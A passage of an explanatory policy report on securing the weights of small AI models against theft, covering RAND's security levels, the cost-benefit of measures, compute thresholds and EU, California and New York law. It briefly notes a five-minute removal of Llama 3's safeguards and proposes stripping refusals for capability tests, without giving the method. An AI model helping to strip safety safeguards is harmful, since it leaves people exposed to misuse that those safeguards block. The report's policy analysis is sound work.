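In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

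RAND assumed that the size of the weights would help protect them, which isn't true of a small model. Its advice on protecting research also leaves out work on smaller models. But RAND says the right level of security depends partly on whether people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. By that test, a small model that is no more capable than a free one needs only ordinary commercial security, however easy it is to copy.

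### Which measures are worth the cost

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is probably the best first step. RAND describes it as a prerequisite for many other controls, and its level 2 keeps weights off employees' own devices. This matters more for small models because their files are more likely to end up on laptops. It costs little money but is somewhat inconvenient, since part of the appeal of a small model is that people can work with it on a laptop. It doesn't protect a model that the owner ships to customers' phones.

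Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. On Nevo's illustrative figures, cutting the number from 50 to 20 would raise the chance of no leak from 36% to 67%. Restricting access need not stop employees' work, because those who only need to use the model can send it requests through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

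Confidential computing, which encrypts the model while it runs, relies on protected hardware, as some of the defences for phones do. The experts strongly favoured it, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for everyday commercial use. A small model is relatively easy to protect this way because it fits on one data-centre chip, whereas a large one needs protection on many chips and the connections between them. Limits on outgoing traffic, another level 4 measure, do little to protect a file this small.

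Many of the stricter measures would cost more than a typical small model is worth. For the owner, a measure pays for itself if

yearly cost < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of theft without and with the measure, and L is the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the owner $2 million and better security would cut its yearly chance from 10% to 2%. That security is worth up to $160,000 a year, which might pay for one specialist but not for the extra guards, custom hardware and isolated storage of level 4. A company that already has these for its largest model can protect a small one in the same place for much less.

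The calculation counts only the owner's loss. If somebody steals a specialist biology model or an abuse filter, much of the harm may fall on other people, and an owner who ignores that harm will spend too little. This is the main argument for making security a legal duty.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to steal the methods that developers use to build models. It also sets out five more security levels, which supplement the 2024 levels for weights. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A small model's methods may also be worth more than its weights, since a rival who knows them can afford to train an equivalent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A competitor might therefore learn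 something about a developer's larger models from a stolen small one, which is a commercial reason to guard even an unremarkable model.

### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models to regulate. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the computer calculates the gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

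6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

| Threshold | Where it applies | The 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose models | about 7 times above |
| 10²⁵ | EU, models presumed to pose systemic risk | about 14 times below |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | about 140 times below |

With the same number of tokens, training even a 40-billion-parameter model would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The total would reach 10²⁵ after about 42 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 420 trillion. The formula leaves out training after the first round, which can add substantially to the total. It also assumes the model uses all its weights for every token, but some designs use only a fraction.

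A fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of capable models as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the small model's 7.2 × 10²³ operations will be enough to match a result that takes 10²⁵ today in about two and a half years, and one that takes 10²⁶ in just under five.

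Thresholds already miss some leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models included some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports the company as saying that many used "considerably less" and that the figure includes later stages of training. A reply to that post notes that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

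Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thinks regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The lower threshold would cover more Claude models, but the small model in the example would still be a factor of 14 below it.

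### European law

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The 8-billion-parameter model qualifies, so its developer must document it and comply with copyright law. Only developers of models in the upper tier, those with "systemic risk", must also protect their models against attack and report serious incidents.

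The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this category. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the kinds of input and output. A small model can therefore fall under the security duty, but only if the Commission knows enough about it to act.

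A small model may also face systemic-risk duties if it was distilled from a larger one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that for a distilled or quantised model, the Commission counts the compute used to train the original. If it does the same when applying the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, a small model distilled from one above the threshold would also exceed it, however little compute its own training used. A company that distils a competitor's model may be unable to calculate the total, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, according to IT之家.

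Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), developers start, as RAND does, by stating which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and they check the backgrounds of people who might get access to unreleased weights, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways*. The theft of a covered model's weights would count as such a breach.

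The code also has an exemption that follows the logic of marginal risk. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which reflects the code, requires encryption of unreleased weights, limits on internal access and protection against insiders. It exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. Most small closed models would probably qualify, even if they were in the upper tier. Deciding which capabilities to compare is difficult, however. A specialist model might be worse than open-weight models at almost everything but better at one dangerous task, and a comparison of general ability would wrongly exempt it.

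People who strip a model's safeguards escape these duties almost entirely. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Volkov's five-minute removal of Llama 3's safeguards could have used at most about 10¹⁷, roughly two million times fewer.

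Developers in the upper tier who fail to comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, with full enforcement powers from August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### American law

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a state law covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning by the developer. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

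New York rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines through the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). The new version has the same compute and revenue thresholds and requires covered companies to describe their security in detail. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law.

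California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York allows 72 hours, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). But both states count a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer who discovers that someone has copied its most powerful model therefore need not report the theft on that ground until a person is hurt, and by then the copies may have spread. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

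Neither law has a clause on distillation. Each counts the computing used to train a model and to change it later, so the count for a small student trained from scratch on a covered model's answers appears to exclude the computing used for the covered model. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own training cost more than $5 million in computing. It would also have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no injury had occurred.

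Even the first version would not have covered many small models. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, training the 8-billion-parameter model would take 500,000 chip-hours and cost $1.25 million, a quarter of the threshold. A 40-billion-parameter student trained on as many tokens would cost $6.25 million and would be covered.

Both states also regulate only "foundation models", which a developer trains on broad data and designs for general use. An abuse filter doesn't fit that definition, and a specialist biology model may not, however much computing went into it. These are the small models whose theft could add the most harm. The duty to describe security covers only "unreleased" weights, and a model already on millions of phones probably no longer counts as unreleased.

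In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule requiring a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't cover open-weight models, and no small closed model would have come close to the threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Other export rules can still require a licence depending on who will receive a technology or how they will use it. Export controls like these restrict what an owner may send abroad but don't require anyone to report a theft.

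### Compute thresholds or capability tests

A compute threshold is simple, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. It also spares small companies and universities the cost of proving that their models are harmless. SB 53 requires California to consider similar advantages when it reviews its definitions, along with whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Such verification is harder while companies keep their compute figures secret.

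Supporters can also argue that leaving out small models does little damage, because most have free equivalents. The scores in the previous section support this for general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover an 8-billion-parameter model would also cover a great many harmless ones, and the law would still treat a message summariser and a virology specialist of the same size identically.

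Capability tests can distinguish those two models. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. To estimate how much a theft would add to attackers' capabilities, testers should give the comparison group the best free model of similar size and remove the refusals from both models.

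Such tests take time, specialist staff and volunteers, which a small company may not have, and the results arrive only after training. The tests can also miss an ability that a more persistent attacker would find. A cheaper measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first round of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers it as a basis for limits on frontier models. Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods. But it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and the average loss on ordinary text would be a poor guide to a specialized model's abilities.

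For small models, the cheapest workable rule may be to require tests only where there is a specific reason for concern, such as training on hazardous biology data that developers leave out of open models. The owner of an ordinary assistant would not have to run any tests. Owners know what data they will use before training starts, so they could tell in advance whether the rule applied to them, which is also one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

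California is unlikely to adopt such a rule through its regular reviews. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but SB 53 directs it to keep that definition aimed at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in the same law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that covering them may require another law.
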